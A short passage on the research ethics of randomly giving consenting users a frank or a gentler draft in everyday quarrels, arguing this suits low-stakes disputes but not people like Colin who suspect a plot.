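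One way to find out is to randomly give consenting users either the frank draft or the gentler one in low-stakes quarrels, then follow up both groups. This would be acceptable for an argument about whose turn it is to drive a parent to the doctor, but not for people in Colin's position, because it would mean telling half of them that the plot they suspect is real to learn how many were right.
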